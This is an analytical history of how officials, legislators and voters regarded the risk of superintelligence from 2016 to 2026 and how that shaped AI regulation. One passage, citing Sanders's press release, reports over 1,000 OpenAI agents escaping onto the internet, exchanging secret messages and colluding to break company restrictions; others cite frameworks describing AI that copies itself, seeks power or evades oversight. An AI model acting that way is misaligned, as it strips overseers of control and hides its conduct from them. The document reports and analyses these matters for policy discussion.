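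AI had become a more prominent issue by the midterm elections in November, but the economy and the cost of living were still well ahead of it in AP-NORC's polling. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the *AI 2027* scenario and is among the people most worried about superintelligence, said in October that AI was an important consideration but that it wasn't, and shouldn't be, the issue most Americans cared about most.

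## What governments and legislators have said

Governments published opinions about superintelligence well before most voters had thought about it. In October 2016 the Obama administration released *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the field by the National Science and Technology Council, a committee of federal agencies. The council concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent machines "should have little impact on current policy".

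The council thought that general AI, its term for AGI, was at least decades away. It also argued that the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies whether or not the fears were justified. It said officials should deal with existing problems of security, privacy and safety, and pay for research on how to manage more capable systems. This argument holds for measures that are useful either way, such as making software harder to hack, but not for those that make sense only if the danger is real, such as an agreement between countries to limit the most powerful systems.

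The council presented its date as the consensus of private-sector experts, although a footnote gave a range of expert opinion from 2030 to centuries away. In the covering letter, two of Obama's technology advisers called it "very unlikely" that machines would match people's general intelligence within 20 years. That fits Etzioni's poll of the same year, but fits less well with surveys that asked for probabilities. In the 2016 round of ESPAI, for example, respondents as a group gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance by 2025. The officials' best guess was close to the experts', but the officials were much surer that general AI would not come early.

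Obama expressed a similar view in an interview with *Wired*. *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), a post by MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky helped found, quotes him as saying that general AI was still "a reasonably long way away". He had told his national security team to worry more about nearer threats, but saw "some prudence" in looking for benchmarks that would show that general intelligence was approaching.

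In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) objected to the council's remark that many people compared AI's promise to that of mobile computing. Hibbard thought the origin of life and the evolution of the human brain were better comparisons, and suspected that the officials knew this but did not want to alarm the public. But so many researchers shared the officials' view that there is no need to suppose the officials were hiding a different one.

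### Europe, 2016 to 2018

Members of the European Parliament softened a warning about AI before they adopted it. In a draft from May 2016, the Parliament's rapporteur wrote that AI might surpass human intellect "within the space of a few decades" and that, if people did not prepare, this could threaten their control over AI and perhaps "the survival of the species". By January 2017, when the Committee on Legal Affairs finished its *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), it had removed the timeframe and the mention of these threats. The resolution that the Parliament passed in February, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), says only that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity "in the long-term".

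"A few decades" was close to survey results at the time, while "in the long-term" fits almost any forecast. Members still wanted research into long-term risks and a guarantee that people would control intelligent machines "at all times". But they thought it appropriate to start with civil liability, such as who should pay when a robot injures someone.

British legislators were more dismissive. *AI in the UK* (2018), a report by the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, says that the committee's members discussed superintelligent machines but concluded that many hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality" and that its real risks were "far more mundane". Citing written evidence from Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, the committee also wrote that there had been "little to no progress" toward AGI. Wooldridge was well placed to describe the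 state of the research, but slow progress in the past is weak evidence about the future, and the committee itself recounted how deep learning had transformed the field within about ten years. OpenAI released its first GPT model two months after the report came out.

### The change in 2023

Senior officials began to talk publicly about losing control of AI in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and that spring's open letters. On May 16 a Senate Judiciary subcommittee questioned Sam Altman. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, read out a line Altman had written in 2015, which called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, which Blumenthal called his own "biggest nightmare". Altman answered the question about jobs. The exchange shows how easily a claim about extinction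 can be mistaken for one about employment. The senators were clearly worried, and Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, wondered whether AI would turn out to be more like the printing press or the atom bomb.

In July the same subcommittee heard the argument in more detail from Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Dario Amodei. In December Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, held a closed forum on "doomsday scenarios".

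Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, said in a speech on October 26 that in "the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could lose control of AI completely, through the kind sometimes called superintelligence. He quoted the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, as Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had done in September. Sunak added that nobody needed to lose sleep over the risk now. His government's scientists wrote in an accompanying paper that there was not enough evidence to rule out an existential threat from future systems, though many experts considered it very unlikely.

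Sunak followed expert opinion more closely than officials had in 2016, but by calling the risk "most unlikely" he still expressed less concern than researchers did in the 2023 ESPAI. He could not have known this, because Grace and colleagues published the results in January 2024.

The next week, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit Sunak had convened. They agreed that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and that one source of risk was "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They did not mention superintelligence or extinction. A text that needs so many signatures usually contains only what the most reluctant government will accept, so the declaration is better evidence of the governments' minimum shared view than of what any one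 of them thought.

### Paris and Washington, 2025

The tone changed at the Paris summit in February 2025. JD Vance, the American vice president, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's statement.

In the speech, Vance compared AI to the steam engine and spoke of a new industrial revolution, which is nearly Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI. He rejected the view that AI's dangers called for restraint, but people often remember the speech as a denial that AI matters much. He was less certain in an interview with *The New York Times* that May, when he said he had read the *AI 2027* scenario. Asked whether the government could pause development if AI got out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

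That month, by contrast, von der Leyen told a budget conference that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050, but now expected it the following year. Scientists later asked her to retract the statement, objecting that the Commission had relied on remarks by the heads of AI companies. She had followed a few people with both inside knowledge and something to sell, rather than most experts. In 2026, the LEAP experts' conditional date for AGI was still around 2050.

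At a House hearing on competition with China in June 2025, Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked whether a loss of control by any country, including the United States, could give rise to an independent superintelligence that the whole world would have to contend with. In September, Blumenthal, whose first concern about AI two years earlier had been jobs, joined Hawley in introducing a bill to test advanced systems. The bill defined artificial superintelligence partly by its ability to escape human oversight.

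### Two opposite conclusions in 2026

In *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, described "a very real fear" that a superintelligent AI could replace humans in controlling the planet. On September 3, 2026, he and Greg Casar, a House Democrat from Texas, announced a bill to prohibit superintelligence permanently. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

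The sponsors based their case mainly on recent events. According to Sanders's press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents had got onto the internet on their own, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took almost two weeks to notice. Sanders argued that if the companies' leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. The incidents support his argument as it applies to the agents companies already have, but some executives dispute that control gets harder as models improve.

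*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Sanders's press release describes systems that "surpass" human intelligence, a stricter standard. The summary's definition is much broader than Bostrom's and would include a machine that only equaled people, so the ban might apply to models already in use if Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang are right that AGI has arrived.

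Other politicians shared the concern but did not want a ban. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quotes Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, who wanted an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards".

At the UN General Assembly on September 22, the day before Sanders and Casar unveiled the text of their bill, President Trump rejected calls to rein in AI and promised that the United States would win superintelligence, according to *Trump rebrands AI, rejects 'globalist scheme' to control tech* (Revell, 2026). "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he said, according to Roll Call. He also dismissed warnings about AI safety by likening them to warnings about climate change, AFP reported in The New Indian Express' *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026). Dafoe and Russell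 had used the same comparison in 2016 to argue for taking the danger seriously.

Trump and Sanders both treat superintelligence as a real prospect, which the White House did not in 2016. They disagree about whether the greater danger is building it or letting China build it first. Trump's speech also makes official language harder to interpret. He dislikes the word "artificial" because it "makes it sound fake", and Stan (2026) reports in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* that American documents will now call AI "super intelligence". If the term appears more often in federal documents, that could reflect the new name rather than a change in belief.

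### Ministers and peers in Britain

British ministers were more guarded. In January 2026 a Labour peer, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, asked the government how it planned to regulate superintelligent AI. The minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replied that people were still debating its definition and "whether it is achievable", according to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). People do still debate both, but only a minority of specialists doubt that it is achievable, as was the case even in Etzioni's poll ten years earlier.

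The government's own agencies had used stronger language. The AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, had warned in December of a possible "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control" in the worst case. The head of MI5, the domestic intelligence service, had spoken of autonomous systems that might evade human oversight. Lloyd said ministers took the institute's research very seriously. The House of Lords Library reports that Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, also said loss of control "warrants close attention". Ministers accepted the danger in general terms but avoided saying whether superintelligence is possible.

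Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the committee that found AI's risks mundane in 2018, now asked how the government could "credibly claim to be taking superintelligence seriously" without even publishing a consultation. Baroness Harding, a Conservative, wanted a commission like the one the philosopher Mary Warnock led on human embryology in 1982, before much of that science was possible. In February another peer asked for an expert group on superintelligence. A minister answered that the government was already taking a "proactive, evidence-led approach", according to Westminster Brief's *AI Superintelligence*.

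Some of this parliamentary interest reflects organized campaigning. In a debate on January 8, published by Parallel Parliament (2026), the Conservative Lord Fairfax called superintelligence "the most pressing issue facing humanity" and thanked ControlAI, a group that campaigns against building it, for help with his speech. Politicians often rely on outside groups for briefings, and he may sincerely hold the views he expressed. But several peers used the same quotations that month, so they may all have had the same briefing.

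### China

Chinese officials have mostly talked about keeping AI under control and have seldom mentioned superintelligence. In July 2023 China's ambassador told the UN Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse". That October the government proposed in its Global AI Governance Initiative that AI should always remain under human control.

In September 2024, a Chinese national standards committee listed in its AI safety framework the possibility that future systems would acquire resources on their own, copy themselves, seek power and try to take control from humans. This is more explicit than anything in the Bletchley Declaration. But it is one item in a long list of risks, most of them about data, content and misuse, and a technical committee does not speak for China's leaders. Vice premier Ding Xuexiang made a milder point about AI at Davos in January 2025, saying that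 nobody can accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work.

The word translated as "controllable" in Chinese technology policy often means that China does not depend on foreign suppliers, or that the state can supervise what a system produces. A promise of controllable AI may therefore have little to do with a machine takeover, although the framework's list clearly covers that risk.

### Surveys of officials

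Speeches come from the politicians most interested in the subject, so surveys are a better guide to what other politicians think. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from American counties, towns and cities in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and 504 in 2023. They knew of only one earlier survey of American policymakers on AI, in which 690 local officials answered questions about particular uses such as self-driving cars.

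| Share of local officials | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| Republicans who agreed | 43% | 68% |
| Democrats who agreed | 75% | 84% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |

The officials surveyed in 2023 were more pessimistic than the researchers who answered ESPAI that year, most of whom leaned toward good outcomes. The questions differed, however, because Hatz and colleagues asked about AI in general, and the officials were probably thinking of nearer-term harms. Across both years, 83% of officials expected AI to increase surveillance, 69% expected more misinformation, and more than half expected it to make a war between great powers more likely.

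Each survey drew a new random sample, so the 20-point change could partly reflect who answered, though it is too large for chance alone. The question about 2100 was also the outcome measure in an experiment, so what some officials read beforehand may have influenced their answers. More than half of the officials said they did not feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI, and most did not expect to have to make any in the next few years. Like ESPAI's respondents, many were probably forming an opinion as they answered.

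Often the only evidence of national legislators' views is a list of those who support a campaign. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians, about 7% of the two houses combined, had backed ControlAI's campaign for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. The list does not show how many of the others disagreed and how many had never considered the question.

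## Whether these attitudes delayed or prompted preparation and regulation

Documenting what people said about superintelligence is easier than showing that it changed what anyone did. People who have studied or lived through this history give four different accounts of the effects of these attitudes.

Some think the world lost decades of preparation because experts dismissed the danger. Wiener and Good had described the problem by the mid-1960s, and the scientists at Villa Serbelloni listed many of the dangers in 1972. When leading researchers call a subject silly, students avoid it and funders ignore it. Early technical work might have produced no useful results, but it would have trained people and built institutions, which take a long time to create.

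Others think waiting was reasonable, because a safety program begun in the 1970s or 1980s would have studied hand-written rules, which have little in common with today's neural networks. Such a program would also have taken money from other research, some of which proved useful.

A third group argues that warnings from the people most afraid of superintelligence helped start the race toward it. Someone who hears that a machine could be the last invention people ever need to make may decide that building it is the most important job in the world. They may also decide to build it first, and carefully, if they hear that a careless builder could kill everyone.

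In the remaining account, most voters tell pollsters they want AI regulated but few vote on the issue, while the companies that would be regulated care a great deal. Politicians therefore side with the companies until something makes voters care as well.

More than one of these accounts can be true. Each also depends on what would have happened if attitudes had been different, which nobody observed, so the most useful cases are those where the accounts lead to different predictions.

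### Safety research before and after 2014

Before 2014 very few people worked on the problem full time, most of them at MIRI or at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005. In January 2015 Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, and that summer the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 teams. Sebastian Farquhar of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, estimated that the world spent less than $2 million on AI safety in 2014 and more than $6 million in 2016. The careers organization 80,000 Hours put spending on catastrophic risks from AI at about $50 million in 2020, when companies were spending billions on making AI more capable. In 2022 it estimated that about 400 people worked directly on these risks, though it thought the number could be from 200 to 1,000.

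If these estimates count roughly the same things, spending doubled about every fifteen months between 2014 and 2020. If the same growth had begun in 2004, spending would have reached $50 million a year by 2010, before deep learning took over the field. People who speak of lost decades have this kind of head start in mind, but much of the money would probably have gone to studying kinds of AI that deep learning later displaced.

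The results of early safety research partly support both sides. MIRI worked mainly on mathematical theories of how an ideal reasoner should make decisions, partly because nobody knew what an advanced AI would look like. In 2020 it reported limited progress on its main line of research, and in 2024 it said it would concentrate on persuading governments and the public. Researchers who studied neural networks achieved more. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training a network on people's judgments about which of two attempts at a task was better. In 2022 OpenAI used a later version of that method to train ChatGPT to follow instructions.

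Safety research was most useful when researchers could test it on the kind of system that companies went on to build, which they could do from about 2012. The lack of safety research therefore seems to have done less harm in the decades before 2012 than in the few years after, when that kind of system existed but hardly anyone was studying how to make it safe.

An early start might have helped more with policy, which depends less on technical details. A British peer recently held up the Warnock committee on human embryology as a model for superintelligence. The committee reported in 1984, and Parliament passed a law based on its work in 1990. But the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilization was already four years old when the committee first met. It was planning for the next steps of a technique that already worked, and machine intelligence had not reached that stage in 1972.

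Fear of superintelligence did not necessarily cause the growth in funding after 2014. Deep learning was beginning to succeed at the same time, and Bart Selman thought this was the main reason his colleagues changed their minds. The timing of Musk's gift is stronger evidence that fear played a part. He publicly recommended Bostrom's book in August 2014, writing that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and gave the money five months later.

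To prove that dismissal delayed preparation, a historian would need to find a proposed project that was feasible with the knowledge of the time, would have been useful later, and failed because experts didn't take the subject seriously. The nearest example is Donald Michie's request for £4,000 to continue the Serbelloni study. It failed, but the other participants' lack of interest could have had several causes, and nobody knows whether two more years of discussion would have produced anything lasting.

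### The dispute over Open Philanthropy's timelines

A similar argument concerns people who did take the danger seriously. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, partly by comparison with the human brain. Her median date for its arrival was about 2050. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied at the time that nobody could get a reliable date this way and that hers was probably too late. In 2025 he complained that Open Philanthropy's long timelines and low estimates of risk had influenced which projects got money and whose views got publicity. He added that all the prize money in its contest for essays challenging its views went to people arguing for later dates or lower risk.

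People familiar with the grantmaker disagreed. One wrote that many of its staff had expected transformative AI within thirty years and put the chance of ruin above 10%. The same person had the impression that most of the safety money went to projects meant for a future in which dangerous AI came early, because many of the staff thought they could make more difference in that future.

That reply is plausible, because a funder should not plan only for its median date. A funder whose median estimate for transformative AI is 2050 may still see a fair chance of it by 2035, and may reasonably spend most of its money on that possibility. If the grantmaker expected AI too late, most other forecasters expected it even later. Cotra's report projected a billion-dollar training run by 2025, while superforecasters surveyed two years later expected the largest run of 2024 to cost $35 million.

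Open Philanthropy's grants would be better evidence than anyone's memory of what its staff believed. A funder that expects transformative AI in thirty years has time to support doctorates, while one that expects it in ten should prefer experiments on existing models and work with the companies building them. Open Philanthropy funded both kinds of work, giving OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and starting a fellowship for doctoral students the next year. Sorting its grants by how soon they could produce results would show whether the balance shifted when the staff's forecasts moved earlier. Cotra, for example, moved her median to 2040 in 2022.

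### Skepticism as a political tool

In 2018 Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophes, argued that people could use doubt about superintelligence for political ends. From the 1950s tobacco companies had promoted doubt about whether smoking caused cancer, and fossil fuel companies later did the same with climate change. These companies could delay regulation by persuading officials and the public that scientists had not settled the question, without having to prove that their products were safe.

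Baum thought that sowing doubt might work even better for superintelligence than it had for tobacco and climate change. Scientists outside the industry studied those subjects, whereas the people who know most about AI often work for companies that would face the rules. Nobody can measure the danger of a machine that does not exist yet, so the doubt could last a long time. Some of the companies also run the search engines and social networks where people read about the subject. Baum thought academics had a different motive for doubt. They remembered the AI winters and did not want another round of grand claims to damage their reputation and funding.

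Baum thought much of the skepticism was sincere. He found no company paying for a campaign to spread it, and he cited a survey of 45 AGI projects in which only two dismissed concerns about the risks. Hubert Dreyfus and John McCarthy had no product to protect when they explained why they weren't worried.

In 2024, when California was considering a bill on catastrophic risks from AI, Yann LeCun said that such regulation rested on an illusion of existential risk. He had held that view for years, but it could also be useful to his employer, Meta, which opposed the bill. Legislators might have heard less about his view, however sincere, if no large company had agreed with it.

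By 2026 the companies' allies were relying on other arguments. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) describes Leading the Future, a network of political groups whose largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The network argues that AI will bring abundance and that regulation protects established companies and helps China. Its donors can argue this without casting doubt on the prospect of very capable machines, and Brockman thinks AGI is more or less here.

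Historians could show that the tobacco industry acted in bad faith because lawsuits brought out internal documents, which revealed that companies had publicly denied what their own scientists told them. Similar documents would settle the question for AI. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told Congress in 2024 that people in policy discussions often treated AGI as a pipe dream or a marketing ploy while the companies' engineers seriously pursued it. This gap between what outsiders and insiders believed could exist without anyone deliberately spreading doubt.

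### How warnings helped to found the laboratories

The evidence that warnings inspired people to build AI companies is unusually direct. Shane Legg wrote his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, and told an interviewer in 2011 that AI was his greatest worry for the century. In 2010 he and Demis Hassabis went to the Singularity Summit, a conference that Yudkowsky's institute had helped start, hoping to interest the investor Peter Thiel in DeepMind, the company they were founding. Thiel became one of its first backers. Musk also invested, and later said he did so to keep an eye on the technology. Google bought the company in January 2014.

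OpenAI began partly as a response to that purchase. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that people almost certainly could not stop AI development, and that it would be better if someone other than Google developed it first. They and several others announced OpenAI that December. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to speed up AGI, by getting many people interested in it, helping DeepMind raise money and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing Yudkowsky, who wanted the opposite, but his claim about DeepMind fits the record.

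Anthropic followed in 2021, when Dario Amodei and others left OpenAI, partly because they disagreed with it about safety. Matthews notes that its founders included Chris Olah, one of the worried people at the 2015 conference, and that Amanda Askell, another of them, went on to shape the personality of the company's model, Claude.

It is much less clear that the warnings brought the technology forward by many years. The image-recognition program that convinced many researchers of deep learning's promise came from Geoffrey Hinton's group at Toronto in 2012, long before Hinton was alarmed. Andrew Ng, who compared the danger to overpopulation on Mars, helped start Google's main deep learning team. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017. All of them had scientific or commercial reasons to do this work even if nobody had mentioned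 superintelligence.

OpenAI's contribution was to scale up language models earlier than its rivals and then release a chatbot to the public. Google had already built a chatbot but had not released it widely, and it hurried to do so after ChatGPT came out. Meta had put a language model for scientists online two weeks before ChatGPT, but withdrew the demonstration within three days because the model made things up. Other companies were evidently close behind, so a world without OpenAI might have reached the same point a year or several years later. Narrowing that range would require comparing Google, Meta and Baidu's plans and budgets for language models before November 2022 with what they spent afterward.

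Some worried people seem to have seen this risk. A participant in the online argument about Open Philanthropy recalled a private talk in 2018 by two people close to the grantmaker. The speakers took short timelines seriously but asked the audience to keep this confidential, because they feared others would conclude that AI was worth building and overlook the danger. If many people kept quiet for that reason, fear of hastening the race may have delayed preparation, but one person's recollection can't show how common such silence was.

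### Institutes and laws from 2023 to 2025

Political scientists have studied whether laws follow public opinion. In 1983 Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro examined 357 changes in American opinion since the 1930s and found that when policy also changed, it moved in the same direction about two thirds of the time. In 2014 Martin Gilens and Page studied 1,779 proposed policies and found that average citizens had almost no influence after accounting for what the rich and organized interests wanted. Critics replied that the rich and the middle class agree on about nine proposals in ten, which leaves few cases for comparing their influence. Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips found in 2012 that American states' policies matched majority opinion only about half the time, and more often when an issue was prominent.

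This research suggests that high salience helps to change the law, but not that it is necessary. For example, hardly any voters in Britain or America were choosing a party because of AI when Rishi Sunak announced the first AI safety institute in fall 2023. The American government followed within days, and Japan, Singapore and several other countries later created their own.

The British case also gives some evidence about cause. That spring the government announced £100 million for a taskforce meant largely to give Britain its own capability in advanced AI. In June it chose Ian Hogarth to lead the taskforce, an investor who had published an essay two months earlier on the need to slow the race to "God-like AI". The taskforce turned to testing for dangers and became the safety institute. The warnings changed the purpose of money already committed, so fear of superintelligence probably explains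 what kind of institution Britain got. In 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and put more emphasis on crime and national security.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on their largest training runs. Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025, on his first day back in office. Polls had not shown any sudden public demand for less regulation, and voters had elected Trump for other reasons.

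California's Senate Bill 1047 was a harder test because it would have imposed costs on powerful companies. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down, and the state could have sued them over mass deaths or $500 million in damage. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

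This seems to fit the salience account, since polls by the bill's supporters found that most Californians favored it but few were likely to base their vote on it. Newsom instead objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, and would miss a small model used in a dangerous setting. He did not openly dismiss the danger, and wrote that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. In the same month he signed more than a dozen other AI bills, on subjects such as deepfakes and digital copies of actors. He may have done so because he took present harms more seriously, or because those bills cost the leading companies less.

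A year later Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The new bill was weaker than the earlier one, and Anthropic had endorsed it. Public priorities cannot explain his change of mind, because fewer than 1% of Americans named technology as the country's most important problem at the end of 2025.

The origins of the European Union's AI Act had even less to do with superintelligence. The Commission proposed it in 2021 to regulate particular uses of AI, such as hiring and policing. Governments began discussing rules for general-purpose systems later that year, before ChatGPT, largely to settle which companies in the supply chain should be responsible for what. But fear of losing control of AI influenced the final text. Its preamble repeats the Bletchley Declaration's words about control and "alignment with human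 intent", and providers of the most capable models have extra duties.

The Commission gained the power to enforce those duties on August 2, 2026. It can now evaluate a model, restrict its sale, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 2024 law had already set that date, so the events of that summer did not cause the change. A historian could measure how much the warnings mattered by checking which clauses entered the law's drafts only after the open letters of 2023.

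### The American orders of 2026

Trump's second administration began by opposing most regulation. In December 2025 the president signed an order against state AI laws. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach* describes the order as a challenge to the will of voters in both Republican and Democratic states. According to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), 65% of Americans that winter thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. So did 43% of the few people who expected AI's effect on the country to be very positive. Most Republicans (53%) also agreed, but this did not change the president's policy.

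On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary system for giving the government early access to the most capable models. Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* (2026) presents it as building on the December order. In the order's text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House still refuses to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". Olaizola Rosenblat argues in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) that the order built the framework needed for real oversight but failed to make it mandatory.

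The order's history suggests that bargaining with companies shaped it more than public pressure did. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) reports that a May draft would have given officials up to 90 days with a model before its developer shared it with other trusted partners. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows up to 30.

Cyberattacks were the main stated reason. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. A House Republican Policy Committee summary (2026) describes models that can find unknown weaknesses in software, write programs to exploit them and carry out complex operations with little human help. People who feared superintelligence had predicted these abilities, and their warnings may have made officials react faster. But a government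 with no opinion about superintelligence would also want to know that a company had built a powerful hacking tool.

On June 12 the Commerce Department went much further, telling Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for every foreign national, inside the United States or abroad, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic switched both models off for all customers to ensure it complied, and restored them on July 1.

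This directive applies only to foreigners, which fits a fear of rivals and spies much better than a fear of superintelligence escaping human control. An uncontrolled superintelligence would be as dangerous in American hands as in foreign ones. Officials may also have chosen export controls because they could use them quickly. Anthropic said the government gave no details of its national security concern.

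Another possible explanation is a grudge. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders* reports that the company had fallen out with the government earlier in the year, after refusing to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A grudge would explain why the directive named only Anthropic, but not why OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Publishing the Commerce Department's letter and the conditions for lifting the directive would help to distinguish these motives.

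In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. By October the administration had not published the framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered. This is a further reason to doubt that public opinion prompted the rules, since a government that wanted credit with worried voters would presumably have announced them.

Forecasters had not expected governments to act so soon. Two days before the directive, the Forecasting Research Institute closed a survey in which the median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of a model on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2030. The directive was not such a restriction, because Anthropic had already released the models. Panelists who expected an early restriction cited Anthropic's decision to hold back an earlier Mythos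 model and the EU's new powers. Those who expected a later one thought such voluntary restraint would take the place of government action.

### The November midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes their victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argues that voters backed limits on AI. She is a Democratic congresswoman who sponsors a bill to regulate advanced models, so this reading of the result helps her case.

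The polls seem to contradict each other. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found before the vote that almost nobody ranked AI first. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports a similar result from the Republican polling firm Cygnal after the vote. But Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites exit polls in which a majority, 56% according to Gage, called data centers a crucial or major factor.

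| Poll | Question | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times*/Siena, October | Most important issue in deciding their vote, with no list of answers | Under 0.5% said AI or data centers | Hashim and colleagues |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | Most important problem facing the country | 3% chose AI | Hashim and colleagues |
| NBC News, October | Most important issue facing the country | 3% chose AI data centers | Reason |
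| Cygnal, after the election | What drove their vote | 1% chose AI | Mills |
| NBC News exit poll | How much AI and data centers mattered to their vote | 56% said they were a crucial or major factor | Gage |

These results can all be right because the polls asked different kinds of questions. Someone choosing a single issue can't pick both the economy and AI, while someone rating each issue separately can call a dozen of them major factors. The exit poll found that many voters cared about AI, and the other polls found that few considered it the most important issue. Neither kind of question measures how many people would have voted differently if nobody had mentioned AI.

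Studies of who won have a similar weakness. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had records of promoting AI. But Republicans in Congress were much friendlier to data centers than Democrats, and Republicans lost for many reasons that year. It would be more useful to compare Republicans who promoted AI with Republicans in similar districts who didn't. Reason reports that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who didn't, which points the other way. But they may have used such advertisements in harder races, or their opponents may have turned against data centers too.

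Political spending raises the same problem. Gage counts $72.3 million from groups focused on AI, including $44.4 million from those favoring regulation. Two of those groups targeted 11 candidates, all of whom lost. But the election went so heavily against one party that a group could get a perfect record just by targeting that party's weakest candidates. A fair test would compare the targets' results with forecasts made before the spending.

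Local ballot measures are the clearest case of opinion becoming law. Mills reports that the side opposing data centers won 40 of 41 contests (Reason counted 39). Voters approved 27 measures against development and rejected 13 that would have helped it. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found large majorities against building a data center nearby. Voters decided these questions directly, so the measures could pass even if AI was nobody's most important issue.

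Superintelligence had little to do with most of this. Reason identifies electricity prices as the main worry about data centers. In Michigan, young union members told a Democratic adviser that they feared for their careers. Hashim and colleagues think AI mattered mostly by adding to concern about jobs, bills and corruption. In one Montana advertisement, Paul Christiano warned of human extinction, but House Democrats' national campaign committee focused on tax breaks for data center developers.

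Votes cast over electricity bills could still slow the development of advanced AI. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria might affect about 45% of the planned expansion in American data centers. Companies could build elsewhere, but no law aimed at superintelligence has yet threatened so much of their planned capacity.

Hashim concluded that AI had not decided most people's votes, but that the election had made strong legislation much more likely. He expected Congress to pass a bill early in 2027 requiring the most powerful models to be tested and approved, though the president would still have to sign it. A large Democratic majority elected over prices and corruption might pass such a bill anyway, so its passage would not prove that public concern about AI was responsible. But if Republicans from places that had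 just voted against data centers supported the bill more often than Republicans from otherwise similar places, that would be good evidence that they were responding to their voters, though those voters may have been thinking about their electricity bills.
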